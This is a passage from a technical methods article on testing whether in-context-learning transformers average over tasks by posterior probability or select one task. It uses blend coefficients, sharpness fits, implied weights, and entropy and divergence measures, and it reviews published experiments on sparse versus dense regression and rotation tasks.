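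Trained transformers can be sensitive enough to their priors for this to work. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins whose probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. On the same sequences from coins of the first kind, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors. However, this experiment changed the prior over functions, not the prior over tasks.

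Yadlowsky and colleagues trained networks on different mixtures of dense and sparse functions. When both kinds made up a substantial share, the networks' errors on each task stayed close to those of single-task networks, as with the equal mixture. These average errors don't show whether a network averages over tasks or selects one, but the same networks' outputs on high-scoring prompts could.

This manipulation takes the most computation, because every new share requires a new network. Networks also differ from one training run to the next, so the tester should train several for each share. The share should stay fixed throughout training. Dalal and colleagues sped up learning about fivefold by starting with 95% rotations and gradually lowering the share to half, but such a schedule leaves some doubt about which prior the network ends up using. The tester could avoid retraining with the approach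 in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning (2026)*, which trains a single transformer on prompts that begin with several other datasets drawn from the same prior, so that the network can adapt to a new prior from the prompt. The tester would then also have to account for the network's remaining uncertainty about the prior.

### Transformers trained on a single task

For tasks with no practical formula for *a* and *b*, such as decision trees or small neural networks, the tester can train a separate transformer on each task and use its outputs as the component predictions. According to *In-Context Occam's Razor*, this is justified because, with enough training, a network trained on the mixture outputs a weighted average of what these single-task networks would output. Yadlowsky et al. and Panwar et al. both compared mixture-trained networks with single-task ones.

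A single-task network trained with squared error gives a prediction but no marginal likelihood, so the tester has to get *w* another way. If the network instead outputs probabilities, the tester can estimate the marginal likelihood by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive outputs in the context. Small errors accumulate at each step, so this works best for short contexts.

The single-task networks also make errors, which matter most when *a* and *b* are close. Training two or three networks on each task with different random seeds shows how large these errors are, but misses any error that all of them share. Where an exact predictor exists for a similar task, the tester should check the method against it. Standard algorithms aren't a safe replacement for the networks. Lasso's average error was close to that of the network Garg and colleagues trained on sparse linear functions,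 but two methods can have similar average errors and still give different answers to the same prompt.

Finally, a single-task network may be unreliable on contexts from the other task. For example, Yadlowsky and colleagues' network trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones. Restricting the test to prompts with *w* between 0.1 and 0.9 limits this problem because, with equal priors, such contexts appear in each network's training data at least one-ninth as often as in the other's.

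### Checklist

1. Write down the list of tasks, their priors and the noise level before looking at any outputs.
2. Compute *w*, *a* and *b*, and test the calculation on sequences whose task is known.
3. Measure the network's usual error on unambiguous prompts, and set the score threshold well above it.
4. Draw prompts from the training distribution, keep every one above the threshold, and report what fraction that is.
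5. If too few prompts qualify, shorten the contexts or change the noise level, and retrain if the noise changes.
6. Compute the outputs that averaging and selection predict for every prompt, sweep and training share before running the network.
7. If single-task networks supply *a* and *b*, report how much they vary between seeds, and drop prompts where that variation is comparable to the score.

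## Testing outputs that are single numbers

A network trained with squared error answers each prompt with one number. To compare its answers across prompts, the tester can rescale them so that task B's prediction becomes 0 and task A's prediction becomes 1:

$$c = \frac{\text{output} - b}{a - b}$$

This is the *blend coefficient*. In the opening example, with the sparse task as task A, *a* is 6 and *b* is 4. The blend coefficient is then 0.34 for an output of 4.68 and 0 for an output of 4.

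The tester plots *c* against the exact posterior *w*, with one point per prompt. If the transformer averages, the points lie on the diagonal, where *c* equals *w*. If it selects, they lie at *c* = 0 when *w* is below 1/2 and at *c* = 1 when *w* is above 1/2.

The plot should show individual prompts, because averaging over prompts with similar posteriors can hide a jump. Suppose a network selects one task, but its estimate of *w* is slightly off, by an amount that varies between prompts. Near *w* = 1/2, some of its coefficients would be 0 and others 1, so their averages would form a smooth S-shaped curve even though the individual points cluster at 0 and 1.

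### Sharpness

To measure how steeply a network responds to the posterior, the tester regresses the log odds of the blend coefficient on the posterior log odds:

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = k + s\,\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The slope *s* is the *sharpness*. When the intercept *k* is 0, the network behaves as if it raised the posterior odds to the power *s* before blending the two predictions. For example, at *w* = 0.75 the odds are 3 to 1. A sharpness of 2 turns them into 9 to 1, which gives a blend coefficient of 0.9.

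| Sharpness | *c* at *w* = 0.6 | *c* at *w* = 0.75 | *c* at *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 1 (averaging) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| selection | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A sharpness below 1 means the network blends the tasks more evenly than the evidence warrants. At 0, it uses the same blend in every context.

A sharpness above 1 can come from partial commitment to one task, or from averaging over tasks with too low a value for the noise. In the setting of Pathak and colleagues, with equal priors, the posterior weight of each linear function is proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is its total squared error on the context. Raising this weight to the power *s* has the same effect as dividing the noise variance σ² by *s*. A network with a sharpness of 4 therefore gives the same outputs as one that averages using half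 the true noise standard deviation. As the noise value used goes to zero, averaging becomes selection. In the transformer that Pathak and colleagues constructed, changing a single scaling factor just before the softmax moves the network along the whole range from averaging to selection.

The intercept usually reflects the prior. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is log 3, the network acts as though the prior odds of task A were three times their true value. A nonzero intercept can also appear when the network uses the right prior but sharpens only the evidence from the examples, in which case the intercept is (1 − *s*) times the prior log odds. This is zero when the priors are equal, which is a good reason to start with equal priors.

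Task A has to be the same task on every prompt. If the tester always gives the label A to the more probable task, *w* never falls below 1/2, and a steep slope becomes hard to tell from a positive intercept.

### Coefficients outside 0 to 1

Trained networks make small errors, and computing the blend coefficient divides those errors by *a* − *b*. If the two predictions differ by 0.01 and the network is off by 0.02, the coefficient is off by 2. In the earlier example with the input (2, 1), the sparse and dense predictions are equal near *y* = 2.35, so the coefficient is meaningless there.

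Errors can also push a coefficient below 0 or above 1, where its log odds don't exist. Dropping those prompts biases the result. For example, if a network averages and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale of the blend coefficient, about 31% of its coefficients exceed 1 on prompts with *w* = 0.95. The rest have a mean of 0.90 instead of 0.95, which corresponds to a sharpness of about 0.74. Clipping the coefficients to just inside the range is no better, because the slope then depends on the clipping point. The log odds are 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Both problems are severe for a network that selects, because its coefficients scatter around 0 and 1 and about half of them fall outside the range.

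It is safer to fit the curve to the outputs themselves. The tester writes the predicted coefficient as

$$c_{k,s}(w) = \frac{e^k w^s}{e^k w^s + (1-w)^s}$$

and chooses *k* and *s* to minimize

$$\sum_{\text{prompts}} \Big(\text{output} - b - c_{k,s}(w)\,(a-b)\Big)^2$$

The fit includes every prompt, whatever its coefficient. A prompt on which *a* and *b* are nearly equal has almost no influence on the fit, but it is still useful for measuring the network's own error.

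If the network selects one task, the fit keeps improving as *s* grows, so the tester should report a lower bound on *s* instead of an estimate. When several queries share a context, the tester should estimate the uncertainty in *s* by resampling whole contexts, because the network's errors on those queries are probably related.

If a coefficient falls outside the range from 0 to 1 by much more than the network's usual error, then *a* or *b* is probably wrong, or the network is using a prediction that belongs to neither task.

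### The comparison by Pathak and colleagues

Pathak and colleagues compared trained transformers with the posterior mean and with a rule that picks the best-fitting function. Before training, they fixed a set of weight vectors, 5 in one mixture and 20 in another. Each vector had 20 weights and a length of √20. Each sequence used one vector from the set, chosen with equal probability. In the comparison, the outputs had noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each vector is a separate task here, so the rule that picks one, which they call "argmin", is hard selection.

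They measured the mean squared distance between the transformer's outputs and those of each rule, for contexts of 1 to 60 examples. They ran each rule with the true weight vectors and with vectors estimated from data by each of two statistical algorithms, which gave six candidates. The posterior mean with the true vectors was the closest to the transformer in every setting.

How much this tells us depends on how far apart the two rules are. For two weight vectors at right angles and the same noise, the distance between averaging and selection works out as follows:

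| Examples in the context | Mean squared distance between the rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.004 |

More vectors keep the rules apart for a little longer, because each additional vector is another candidate that might fit the context. With 20 vectors at right angles, the distance falls to about 0.002 by the eighth example. So the comparison can separate averaging from selection only at the short end of the range, and at most of the 60 lengths the two rules give practically the same answers. (The reason is how much evidence each example carries in this setting, which a later section works out.)

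The result at the short lengths is good evidence against hard selection, since a network that selected one task would have matched the argmin rule there. It is weaker evidence that the sharpness is 1. Suppose there are two tasks and the posterior probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean squared distance of a network with a sharpness of 2 would then be about 1% of (*a* − *b*)² from averaging and about 5% from selection, so the network would count as closer to averaging even though it responds to the evidence much too strongly. Fitting the sharpness would detect this.

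### Recovering the implied weights

The blend coefficient uses one output at a time, but with linear functions the tester can recover the whole function that the network applies in a given context. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues introduced this method in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) to find out which regression algorithm a transformer resembles. They held the context fixed, fed the network many new queries, and fitted a linear function to its answers by least squares. The fitted weights are the network's *implied weights* for that context.

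Let θ_A and θ_B be the weight vectors that the two component predictors use on the same context. Since the posterior doesn't depend on the query, a network that averages has implied weights

$$\hat\theta = w\,\theta_A + (1-w)\,\theta_B$$

while a network that selects has implied weights θ_A or θ_B. The implied weights therefore give one blend coefficient for the whole context:

$$c = \frac{(\hat\theta - \theta_B)\cdot(\theta_A - \theta_B)}{\lVert\theta_A - \theta_B\rVert^2}$$

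Fitting a linear function to the network's answers combines all the queries and provides two checks. If no linear function fits well, the network may be changing its blend from query to query. If the fitted weights lie far from the line through θ_A and θ_B, the network is doing something that neither averaging nor selection describes. A single output can't reveal this second problem, because every number lies somewhere on the line through *a* and *b*.

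With more than two tasks, a single output can't determine how much weight each task receives, but the implied weights often can. For a mixture of five of the 20-dimensional vectors that Pathak and colleagues used, the tester could regress the 20 implied weights on the five vectors to recover each vector's weight, as long as no vector is a linear combination of the others. Comparing the logarithms of these five weights with those of the posteriors would again give a sharpness.

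Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions of a 16-layer network trained on noiseless regression problems with eight weights closely matched those of ordinary least squares. Networks of other depths resembled other algorithms, and deeper and wider networks matched the Bayesian predictor more closely. A sharpness other than 1 in a small network may therefore reflect limited capacity, and a tester should repeat the measurement on a larger network before drawing conclusions about transformers in general.

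### A mixture with one telltale weight

Panwar and colleagues applied this method to their mixture in which each function's first weight is always 3 in one task and −3 in the other. The other nine weights came from the standard normal distribution in both tasks, and the outputs had no noise. They recovered the implied weights from 20 queries per context.

The first implied weight is especially easy to interpret. If *w* is the posterior probability of the task with first weight 3, averaging implies a first weight of

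$$3w - 3(1-w) = 6w - 3$$

At *w* = 0.75 this is 1.5, whereas selection implies 3. Suppose a context has one example, the first number in its input is 1, and the squares of the other nine sum to 9, their expected total. The log odds are then two-thirds of the output, so an output of 1.65 gives a posterior of 0.75.

Both sets of implied weights reproduce the output of 1.65 exactly, because the other nine weights make up for the difference in the first. The tester therefore can't tell selection from averaging by checking how well the implied function fits the context. But the two sets of weights are far apart, with a difference of 1.5 in the first weight and a mean squared difference of 0.25 over all ten.

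Panwar and colleagues report that the network's implied weights were "almost exactly identical" to those of the exact average at every context length. The first implied weight started near 0 and approached 3 or −3 as examples accumulated. Selection would also make the mean over many prompts change gradually, because the network would pick the wrong task less often on longer prompts. The close match in squared distance is better evidence of averaging, because squared differences on individual prompts can't cancel out.

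They compared the network with the best predictor for each task, the exact average for the mixture, and least squares. They did not run a hard-selection baseline, but one of their variations comes close to one. They trained another network with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and tested it on contexts in which the first number of every input was 0. Such examples give no information about the first weight, so the posterior probability of the likelier task stays at 2/3 however many there are. The first weight should then be 1 if the network averages and 3 if it selects. It was about 1, both on these contexts and on empty ones.

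This result rules out hard selection on those prompts, but the network could have passed the test without using any evidence. At the start of each training sequence it had to produce an output with no examples, and a first weight of 1 is the average over the training data. The network could have memorized that value and output it whenever the examples were uninformative. Contexts that moved the posterior to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 would test whether the blend changes with the evidence.

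### Later evidence

Theoretical work since 2023 suggests that transformers can average over tasks. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) proves that a transformer can compute posterior weights for a mixture of three or more linear functions using only products, linear maps and a softmax. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that compares the context with a set of reference functions and combines their answers with softmax weights, and their construction also covers nonlinear functions. A trained network may not use the same method, however, and even if it does, a softmax with a large enough scaling factor comes arbitrarily close to selecting one task.

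Later experiments qualify the result of Pathak and colleagues in a different way. A network might learn to average over a fixed list of weight vectors, or over the whole population from which the list was drawn. If the weights are normally distributed, the second predictor is ridge regression.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared networks with both predictors, which they call memorizing and generalizing. They varied the number of training functions and the length of training in three settings, one of which was noisy linear regression with eight weights. The networks' outputs were close to the memorizing predictor when there were few functions and to the generalizing one when there were many. With intermediate numbers of functions, the outputs first resembled the generalizing predictor and moved towards the memorizing one as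 training continued. For sequences of symbols, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the number of training sources and the length of training.

Panwar and colleagues had already seen this pattern in noisy regression with eight weights. With up to 64 training vectors, the network's predictions matched the average over those vectors. With 4,096 or more, they matched ridge regression, and in between they matched neither. Pathak and colleagues used mixtures of 5 and 20 vectors, which fall in the range where one would expect an average over the training vectors, although the exact boundaries probably depend on the setting.

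Wurgaft and colleagues used a *relative distance* to measure where a network lies between the two predictors. It is 0 at the generalizing predictor and 1 at the memorizing one. For numerical outputs, it equals the blend coefficient only when they lie between the two predictors. With ordinary distances, a network that resembles neither predictor can score about 0.5, just like one halfway between them, so interpreting the score also requires the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues plot as well.

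Both of their predictors are averages, so a score near either end is not evidence against averaging. They also model a network's output as a weighted blend of the two predictors, but the weights depend on the training conditions and are not the posterior probabilities of tasks given a context.

When a test uses a fixed list of functions, a network that has learned the generalizing predictor can be far from both averaging and selection over the list, and its blend coefficients would then be hard to interpret. The tester should therefore include ridge regression as a third reference, or draw new functions for every training sequence so that there is no list to memorize.

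## The sparse versus dense regression test

Exact averaging would not have produced the in-between predictions that Yadlowsky and colleagues found on functions with around four nonzero weights, although the transformer seems to be blending two tasks there.

### The experiment

The network had 9.5 million parameters and trained for a million steps of 1,024 sequences each, about a billion in total. Every input was a list of 20 standard normal numbers. Half the sequences used dense functions, with 20 normally distributed weights, and the other half used sparse functions, with two nonzero weights in random positions. Yadlowsky and colleagues scaled the weights so that the outputs had variance 1 under both tasks, and they added no noise in the main experiments. They compared the network with two specialists of the same design, each trained on one task.

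The main comparison used contexts of 16 examples. That is too few to determine 20 weights, so even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of 1 − 16/20, or 0.2, on dense functions. On both sparse and dense prompts, the mixture network's error was close to that of the matching specialist. Each specialist did poorly on the other's task. The pattern held at other context lengths, apart from small deviations that faded quickly as examples accumulated.

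Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested functions with other numbers of nonzero weights, which neither specialist had trained on as a separate task. The mixture network's errors still compared well with the specialists', which at first suggested that it was choosing one task's knowledge or the other's. For each number of nonzero weights, they also measured the mean squared difference between the mixture network's predictions and each specialist's, and divided it by the mean squared difference between the two specialists' predictions. The mixture network's predictions were nearly identical to the sparse specialist's on very sparse functions and to the dense specialist's on very dense ones, but they differed from both on functions with around four nonzero weights.

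### Why the error curves can't decide

Weights on any two of the 20 positions can reproduce any two outputs exactly, because this only requires solving two equations with two unknowns. After two examples, all 190 pairs of positions therefore still fit, whatever function generated the data. The third example adds an equation but no unknown, so with probability one, a pair can fit all three examples only if the function that generated the data has at most two nonzero weights.

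From the third example on, the posterior of the sparse task is therefore 0 on dense data, because no sparse function fits, and 1 on sparse data. Dense functions also fit sparse data, because the tasks are *nested*, meaning that every sparse linear function is also a possible setting of 20 weights. But the dense task spreads its probability over all combinations of three outputs, and those that a sparse function can produce form a set so thin that the dense task gives it probability zero.

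Averaging and selection thus predict the same output for every prompt from the training distribution with three or more examples. They also agree before the first example, when the best prediction for both tasks is 0. An error curve can separate them only at one and two examples, where the best possible error on dense functions is still 0.95 and 0.90. Matching the specialists at other prompt lengths shows that the network learned both tasks, but not whether it averages over them or selects one when the task is uncertain.

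The same applies to the network that Panwar and colleagues trained on a mixture of sparse and dense functions. The sparse functions had three nonzero weights out of 20, and four examples are enough to identify the task. The network's errors were close to those of the specialists, and to those of least squares on dense prompts and Lasso on sparse ones. Its implied weights also agreed with theirs. Panwar and colleagues didn't compare the network with the exact average because the exact sparse prediction seemed intractable to compute. With only three nonzero weights, however, a computer can sum over the possible sets of positions very quickly.

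In their first, failed attempts, they didn't scale the outputs, which had variance 20 under the dense task and 3 under the sparse one. Trained on equal shares of dense and sparse sequences, the network followed least squares on both kinds of prompt. They suspected that the dense task's larger outputs were dominating the training signal, and either scaling the outputs or raising the share of sparse sequences to 87% solved the problem. These runs used a curriculum, which starts training on smaller problems. Without the curriculum, even a network trained on 87% sparse sequences followed least squares after 500,000 steps, though it had learned the sparse task by step 800,000.

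A network at that earlier stage gives the dense answer to every prompt. It would seem to select one task if tested only on ambiguous prompts, although it has not learned the other task. The tester has to check performance on unambiguous sparse prompts first.

### What exact averaging predicts at four nonzero weights

When the context contains 16 noiseless examples from a function with four nonzero weights, no function with two nonzero weights fits them. The sparse task therefore has posterior probability zero, and exact averaging gives the dense prediction, which here is the least-squares fit with the smallest weights. *In-Context Occam's Razor* uses the same argument for a different pair of nested tasks, in which the smaller task has zero marginal likelihood on noiseless data from the larger one.

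Exact selection, like exact averaging, gives the dense prediction, so an output between the specialists' predictions matches neither. Such an output is evidence against a clean switch between tasks, as Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded, but it isn't evidence that the network weights the tasks by their true posterior probabilities.

Even the case against a switch needs one more step, because the published distances are averages over prompts. Let *c* be the blend coefficient, with the dense specialist's prediction at 0 and the sparse specialist's at 1. As fractions of the squared gap between the specialists, the squared distances to the two predictions are *c*² and (1 − *c*)², and they add up to

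$$c^2 + (1-c)^2 = 1 - 2c(1-c)$$

Suppose the network matches the sparse specialist on half the prompts and the dense one on the other half, and the gap between the specialists is similar on both halves. Each mean distance is then 0.5, which looks like a compromise, but the two distances sum to 1. If the network instead answers halfway between the specialists on every prompt, each distance is 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. The network's errors tend to raise the sum, so a sum well below 1 would be good evidence of blending within single prompts. Yadlowsky and colleagues discuss the two distances separately and don't check their sum.

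They also say they found similar results after adding noise to the outputs, though they don't give the noise level. The averaging interpretation still doesn't hold for the main results, but noise changes what the two accounts predict. A function with two nonzero weights can then explain data from a function with four if two of the four are small enough.

With 16 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and weights whose squares sum to 1, a rough calculation shows that the sparse and dense tasks are equally probable when the squares of the two largest weights make up about 97% of that sum. Above that, the sparse task is usually more probable. This happens for roughly one function in five when there are four normally distributed weights.

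At this noise level most contexts still leave little doubt about the task, so averaging and selection would both give nearly the sparse answer on some prompts and nearly the dense answer on the rest. Both would therefore produce intermediate mean distances. With more noise, more prompts would be ambiguous, and averaging would give intermediate outputs on those. The remark about noise is compatible with either account, and telling them apart requires comparing the outputs with the exact posterior on each prompt.

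### Three explanations for the in-between outputs

If the network isn't averaging exactly, at least three explanations for its in-between predictions are plausible, and they may all be partly right.

**The network may use approximate likelihoods.** To assign a posterior of exactly zero, the network must rule out a task on any misfit at all. A network with limited precision would more likely tolerate small misfits, as if the outputs were slightly noisy. If it behaves as though the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the calculation above also applies approximately to noise-free prompts. As the number of nonzero weights rises, two weights nearly explain fewer of the functions, so the network's outputs move gradually, on average, from the sparse specialist's toward the dense specialist's. This would happen whether the network averages or selects.

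Bai and colleagues derived the exact predictor for their mixture of noise levels and found that each posterior weight contains the determinant of a matrix built from the inputs. They note that a transformer computing this predictor directly would have to approximate those weights. The sparse and dense tasks require similar determinants, one for each of the 190 pairs of positions in the sparse task and one for the dense task, so there is reason to expect some approximation here too.

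The network may be interpolating outside its training data. The dense task can produce a function with four large weights and 16 within 0.02 of zero, but this is so unlikely that a billion training sequences almost certainly contained no such function. In training, the two largest weights accounted for all of the summed squares in sparse functions and about 40% on average in dense ones. With four nonzero weights, they account for about 87%. Bayes' rule still gives an answer there, but training never penalised the network for giving a different one, and a network that interpolated smoothly between the two familiar cases would give intermediate outputs.

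*In-Context Occam's Razor* reports something similar for sequences of symbols. The network was trained on two kinds of sequence, one where the next symbol depended on the last symbol and one where it depended on the last three. It was also tested on an unfamiliar kind, where the next symbol depended on the last two. On the familiar kinds, the network's output was clearly closest to the matching statistics, with relative gaps of 1.6 and 1.1 between the best and second-best match. On the unfamiliar kind, the gap was only 0.11, and the output didn't clearly follow the statistics for either two or three symbols. As with four nonzero weights, the larger task contains all the unfamiliar cases. Without the exact posterior for those sequences, it isn't clear how far the outputs were from averaging.

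**The outputs may be in between because the network is too small.** Yadlowsky and colleagues also trained networks with 0.2 million and 1.2 million parameters on the same mixture. The 1.2-million-parameter network did about as well as the largest one on dense prompts, but both smaller networks did significantly worse on sparse prompts. So capacity limits performance on the sparse task first, which makes sense given the number of pairs to consider. They compared the networks' errors, not how far their predictions were from the specialists'. If capacity is the cause, the range of sparsities with in-between outputs should narrow as the network grows, which there is no reason to expect if the network is interpolating.

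### Lines and sinusoids

To find out whether the in-between outputs reflect a general ability to combine tasks, Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a network trained on both lines and sinusoids with sums of the two. Its predictions were erratic unless the line or the sinusoid dominated. The researchers concluded that the interpolation seen with linear functions isn't a bias that transformers carry over to other tasks.

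That conclusion seems right, but the failure is little evidence about averaging. The mixture has a correct answer for a function with four nonzero weights, which belongs to the dense task, but the sum of a line and a cosine belongs to neither task. The specialist for sinusoids also predicted badly on these sums, while the one for lines roughly found the line of best fit. A network that averaged the two specialists' answers would therefore inherit the sinusoid specialist's bad predictions, and its outputs could look erratic even if it weighted the answers sensibly.

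The experiment supports the second explanation. Far from the training data, these networks don't follow any simple rule that their behaviour on familiar prompts would suggest.

### A version that could decide

A better test keeps most of the original design. There are still 20 inputs, half the functions are dense and half have two nonzero weights, and outputs are scaled to variance 1 before noise is added. The main change is to add noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 to every output, in training and in the test.

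Setting σ = 0.5 keeps longer contexts ambiguous. With 16 examples from a function with two nonzero weights, the posterior odds in favour of the sparse task are typically only about 10 to 1, whereas at σ = 0.1 they would be hundreds of millions to one. The sparse and dense predictions still differ by about 0.6 on these σ = 0.5 prompts, where the noiseless outputs have a standard deviation of 1. Shorter contexts leave more doubt about the task, so a range of about 4 to 16 examples should contain plenty of usable prompts.

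The exact calculation uses the densities $p_S$ introduced earlier, one for each pair of positions *S*. Let $X$ hold the inputs in the context, **y** the outputs and **x** the query, with a subscript *S* for the inputs in those two positions alone. The nonzero weights have variance 1/2, so the sparse prediction is

$$a = \frac{\sum_S p_S(\mathbf y)\;\mathbf x_S^\top\big(X_S^\top X_S + 2\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X_S^\top\mathbf y}{\sum_S p_S(\mathbf y)}$$

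This is a weighted average of 190 ridge regressions. Dense weights have variance 1/20, so the dense prediction is a single ridge regression:

$$b = \mathbf x^\top\big(X^\top X + 20\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf y$$

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, as before.

The tester draws prompts from the training distribution, keeps those where averaging and selection would give clearly different outputs, and fits the sharpness. The specialists are no longer needed as references, because *a* and *b* are exact, but they are still useful for checking that networks of this size can learn each task at this noise level.

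A second set of prompts can then return to functions with four nonzero weights. With noise, the sparse task's posterior is positive on these prompts too, and the same formulas apply. Using networks of several sizes would help to separate the three explanations:

| Ambiguous prompts from training | Functions with four nonzero weights | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness near 1 | Outputs match the exact average | Averaging, with accurate likelihoods |
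| Sharpness near 1 | Outputs don't match it | Averaging in training, interpolation outside it |
| Sharpness approaches 1 as networks grow | Match improves as networks grow | Averaging, limited by capacity |
| Outputs jump from *b* to *a* near a posterior of 1/2 | Outputs jump there too | Selection |

A network could also have a stable sharpness other than 1. The tester should then recompute the posterior with other values of σ and check whether a single value fits the outputs on both sets of prompts. If one does, the network probably averages over tasks, but with the wrong noise level.

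### Has anyone run it?

No published experiment up to October 2026 appears to combine a mixture of sparse and dense regression tasks, known noise, and a comparison with both exact averaging and selection on ambiguous prompts, though two come close.

The regression experiment in *In-Context Occam's Razor* uses two tasks with noiseless outputs. The dense task has 10 or 20 normally distributed weights, and in the simple task the second half of the weights is always zero. On prompts from the simple task, the network's predictions were much closer to a least-squares fit on the first half of the input coordinates than to a fit on all of them, even when both fitted the context perfectly. The paper presents this as a preference for the simpler explanation and derives that preference from the posterior.

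But the comparison focuses on contexts with at least half as many examples as weights. With 20 weights, the eleventh example identifies the task, for the same reason that the third example does in the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues. The paper's appendix concludes that the simple task's posterior is then close to 1, but it gets there by dividing a density over a small set of possible outputs by a density over a much larger one, and the two aren't comparable. The exact posterior is 1. The paper's conclusion still holds, but averaging and selection give the same predictions on those prompts.

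The same design could still provide an easy test. With one to ten examples, both tasks fit the context, and the shorter of these contexts often leave doubt about which task produced them. The two least-squares fits then give each task's exact prediction, and the posterior has a simple formula. Someone with the trained network would only need to compare its outputs on individual short prompts with what averaging and selection each predict, instead of averaging the distances over 2,000 contexts.

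The other closely related study is *LinearPFN*, in which Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 31.5 million parameters as a tool for statisticians. The training data were noisy regressions in which each possible effect is either exactly zero or normally distributed. For up to five input variables, they could list every combination of active effects, compute the exact posterior, and check the network's outputs against it. One output is the expected size of each effect, averaged over all the combinations, so an effect that is active with probability one half should get half the size it would have if it were certainly active.

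Averaging gives this kind of answer, but Schiekiera and colleagues trained their network to produce it, with the true effects as targets. They also explicitly trained it on which effects were active, which isn't part of an ordinary transformer's training. They wanted a fast approximation to the posterior, so they had no reason to ask whether the network commits to one explanation when the data are ambiguous. Their work does show that the most demanding part of the test, checking a transformer against an exact posterior, is practical for noisy sparse regression.

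## Testing outputs that are probability distributions

A network that outputs a probability for every possible answer gives the tester much more to compare than a single number, if the tester looks at more than the top answer. In the rotation experiment by Dalal and colleagues, averaging after one example gives the symbol that the rotation implies a probability of 0.533, as found earlier, which makes it the top answer. It would still be the top answer if the posterior of the rotation task were only 0.01, because it would get 0.076 and the other unused symbols 0.066 each. It is also the top answer if the network selects the rotation task. The probabilities therefore differ, but the top answer is the same, whether the network averages with the right posterior, averages with a badly wrong one, or doesn't average at all.

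### Entropy, divergence and calibration

The *entropy* of a distribution measures how spread out it is. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and log₂ *m* bits when *m* answers are equally likely. Dalal and colleagues compare the entropy of the network's output with that of the exact average and report the mean absolute difference, or entropy error.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, used the same measure on transformers that learned only arbitrary one-to-one maps of 20 symbols. They point out that two different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, a network that gave 0.533 to the wrong unused symbol would have no entropy error. They therefore also computed the KL divergence between the network's output and the exact prediction, which was only about 0.001 bits for new inputs. This shows that a small transformer can learn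 the arbitrary-map half of the mixture, but not how a transformer handles two tasks. The paper explicitly leaves general model selection out of its claims.

The divergence from the exact average to the network equals the extra loss described earlier, and it is infinite for a network that selects the rotation task after one example. Agarwal and colleagues report the divergence from the network to the exact average, which ignores answers that the network gives zero probability and would be only 0.91 bits for the same network. A test for selection should use the first direction, or the total variation distance, which is 0.47 whichever task the network selects.

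A network is *calibrated* if the answers it gives a probability of, say, 0.53 are right 53% of the time. A network that selected the rotation task after one example would give its answer a probability of 1 but be right on only 53% of the training mixture, so it would be miscalibrated. But a network doesn't have to output the exact posterior to be calibrated. It could ignore the example and give each of the 16 symbols a probability of 1/16. Good calibration can therefore be evidence against selection, but it doesn't show that the network averages correctly.

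As with blend coefficients, the tester should look at individual prompts before averaging across them. Suppose a network selects the rotation task on 29% of one-example prompts and the arbitrary map on the rest. Its entropy is 0 bits on the rotation prompts and 3.91 bits on the others, but the mean is 2.77 bits, the same as if the network averaged over the two tasks. Agarwal and colleagues plotted eight sequences separately to guard against this artefact.

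### The exact predictions for rotations

With equal priors, the marginal likelihoods given earlier lead to these posterior odds of the rotation task after *k* pairs with the same shift:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = 15 \times 14 \times \cdots \times (17-k)$$

For one pair the product is empty and the odds are 1 to 1.

The arbitrary map spreads its probability evenly over the 16 − *k* unused symbols. Averaging therefore gives

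$$P(y) = \begin{cases} w + \dfrac{1-w}{16-k} & \text{if the rotation implies } y \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-w}{16-k} & \text{if } y \text{ is any other unused symbol} \end{cases}$$

and 0 for symbols that have already appeared as outputs. The entropies under the two accounts follow directly:

| Examples with the same shift | Posterior of rotation task | Entropy under averaging | Entropy under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
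| 0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 0 or 3.91 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.01 | 0 |

After one example the tasks are tied, so the definition of selection doesn't determine which one the network picks. But either choice is more than one bit away from averaging.

The tester can also turn the calculation around and ask what posterior the network's output implies. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to the symbol the rotation implies. Solving the first line of the formula for *w* gives

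$$\hat w = \frac{p - \frac{1}{16-k}}{1 - \frac{1}{16-k}}$$

Dalal and colleagues call this the *implicit class posterior*. It is the blend coefficient for a single symbol, whose probability is 1 under the rotation task and 1/(16 − *k*) under the arbitrary map. If a network gives this symbol a probability of 0.80 after two examples, its implicit posterior is 0.78, well below the correct value of 0.938.

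Since the formula uses only one of the output probabilities, it misses any error in how the network divides the rest. Absolute differences also make errors near 0 and 1 look small. A network with an implicit posterior of 0.98 after three examples is off by only 0.015, but its odds are 49 to 1 instead of 210 to 1. The log odds are more informative for estimating the sharpness.

### What the trained networks did

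Dalal and colleagues' smallest network, with 2.8 million parameters, had an entropy error of 0.12 bits and a mean error of 0.04 in the implicit posterior. They count this as successful Bayesian model selection. But they measure success only by distance from the exact average, and a network that selects one task would have scored about the same.

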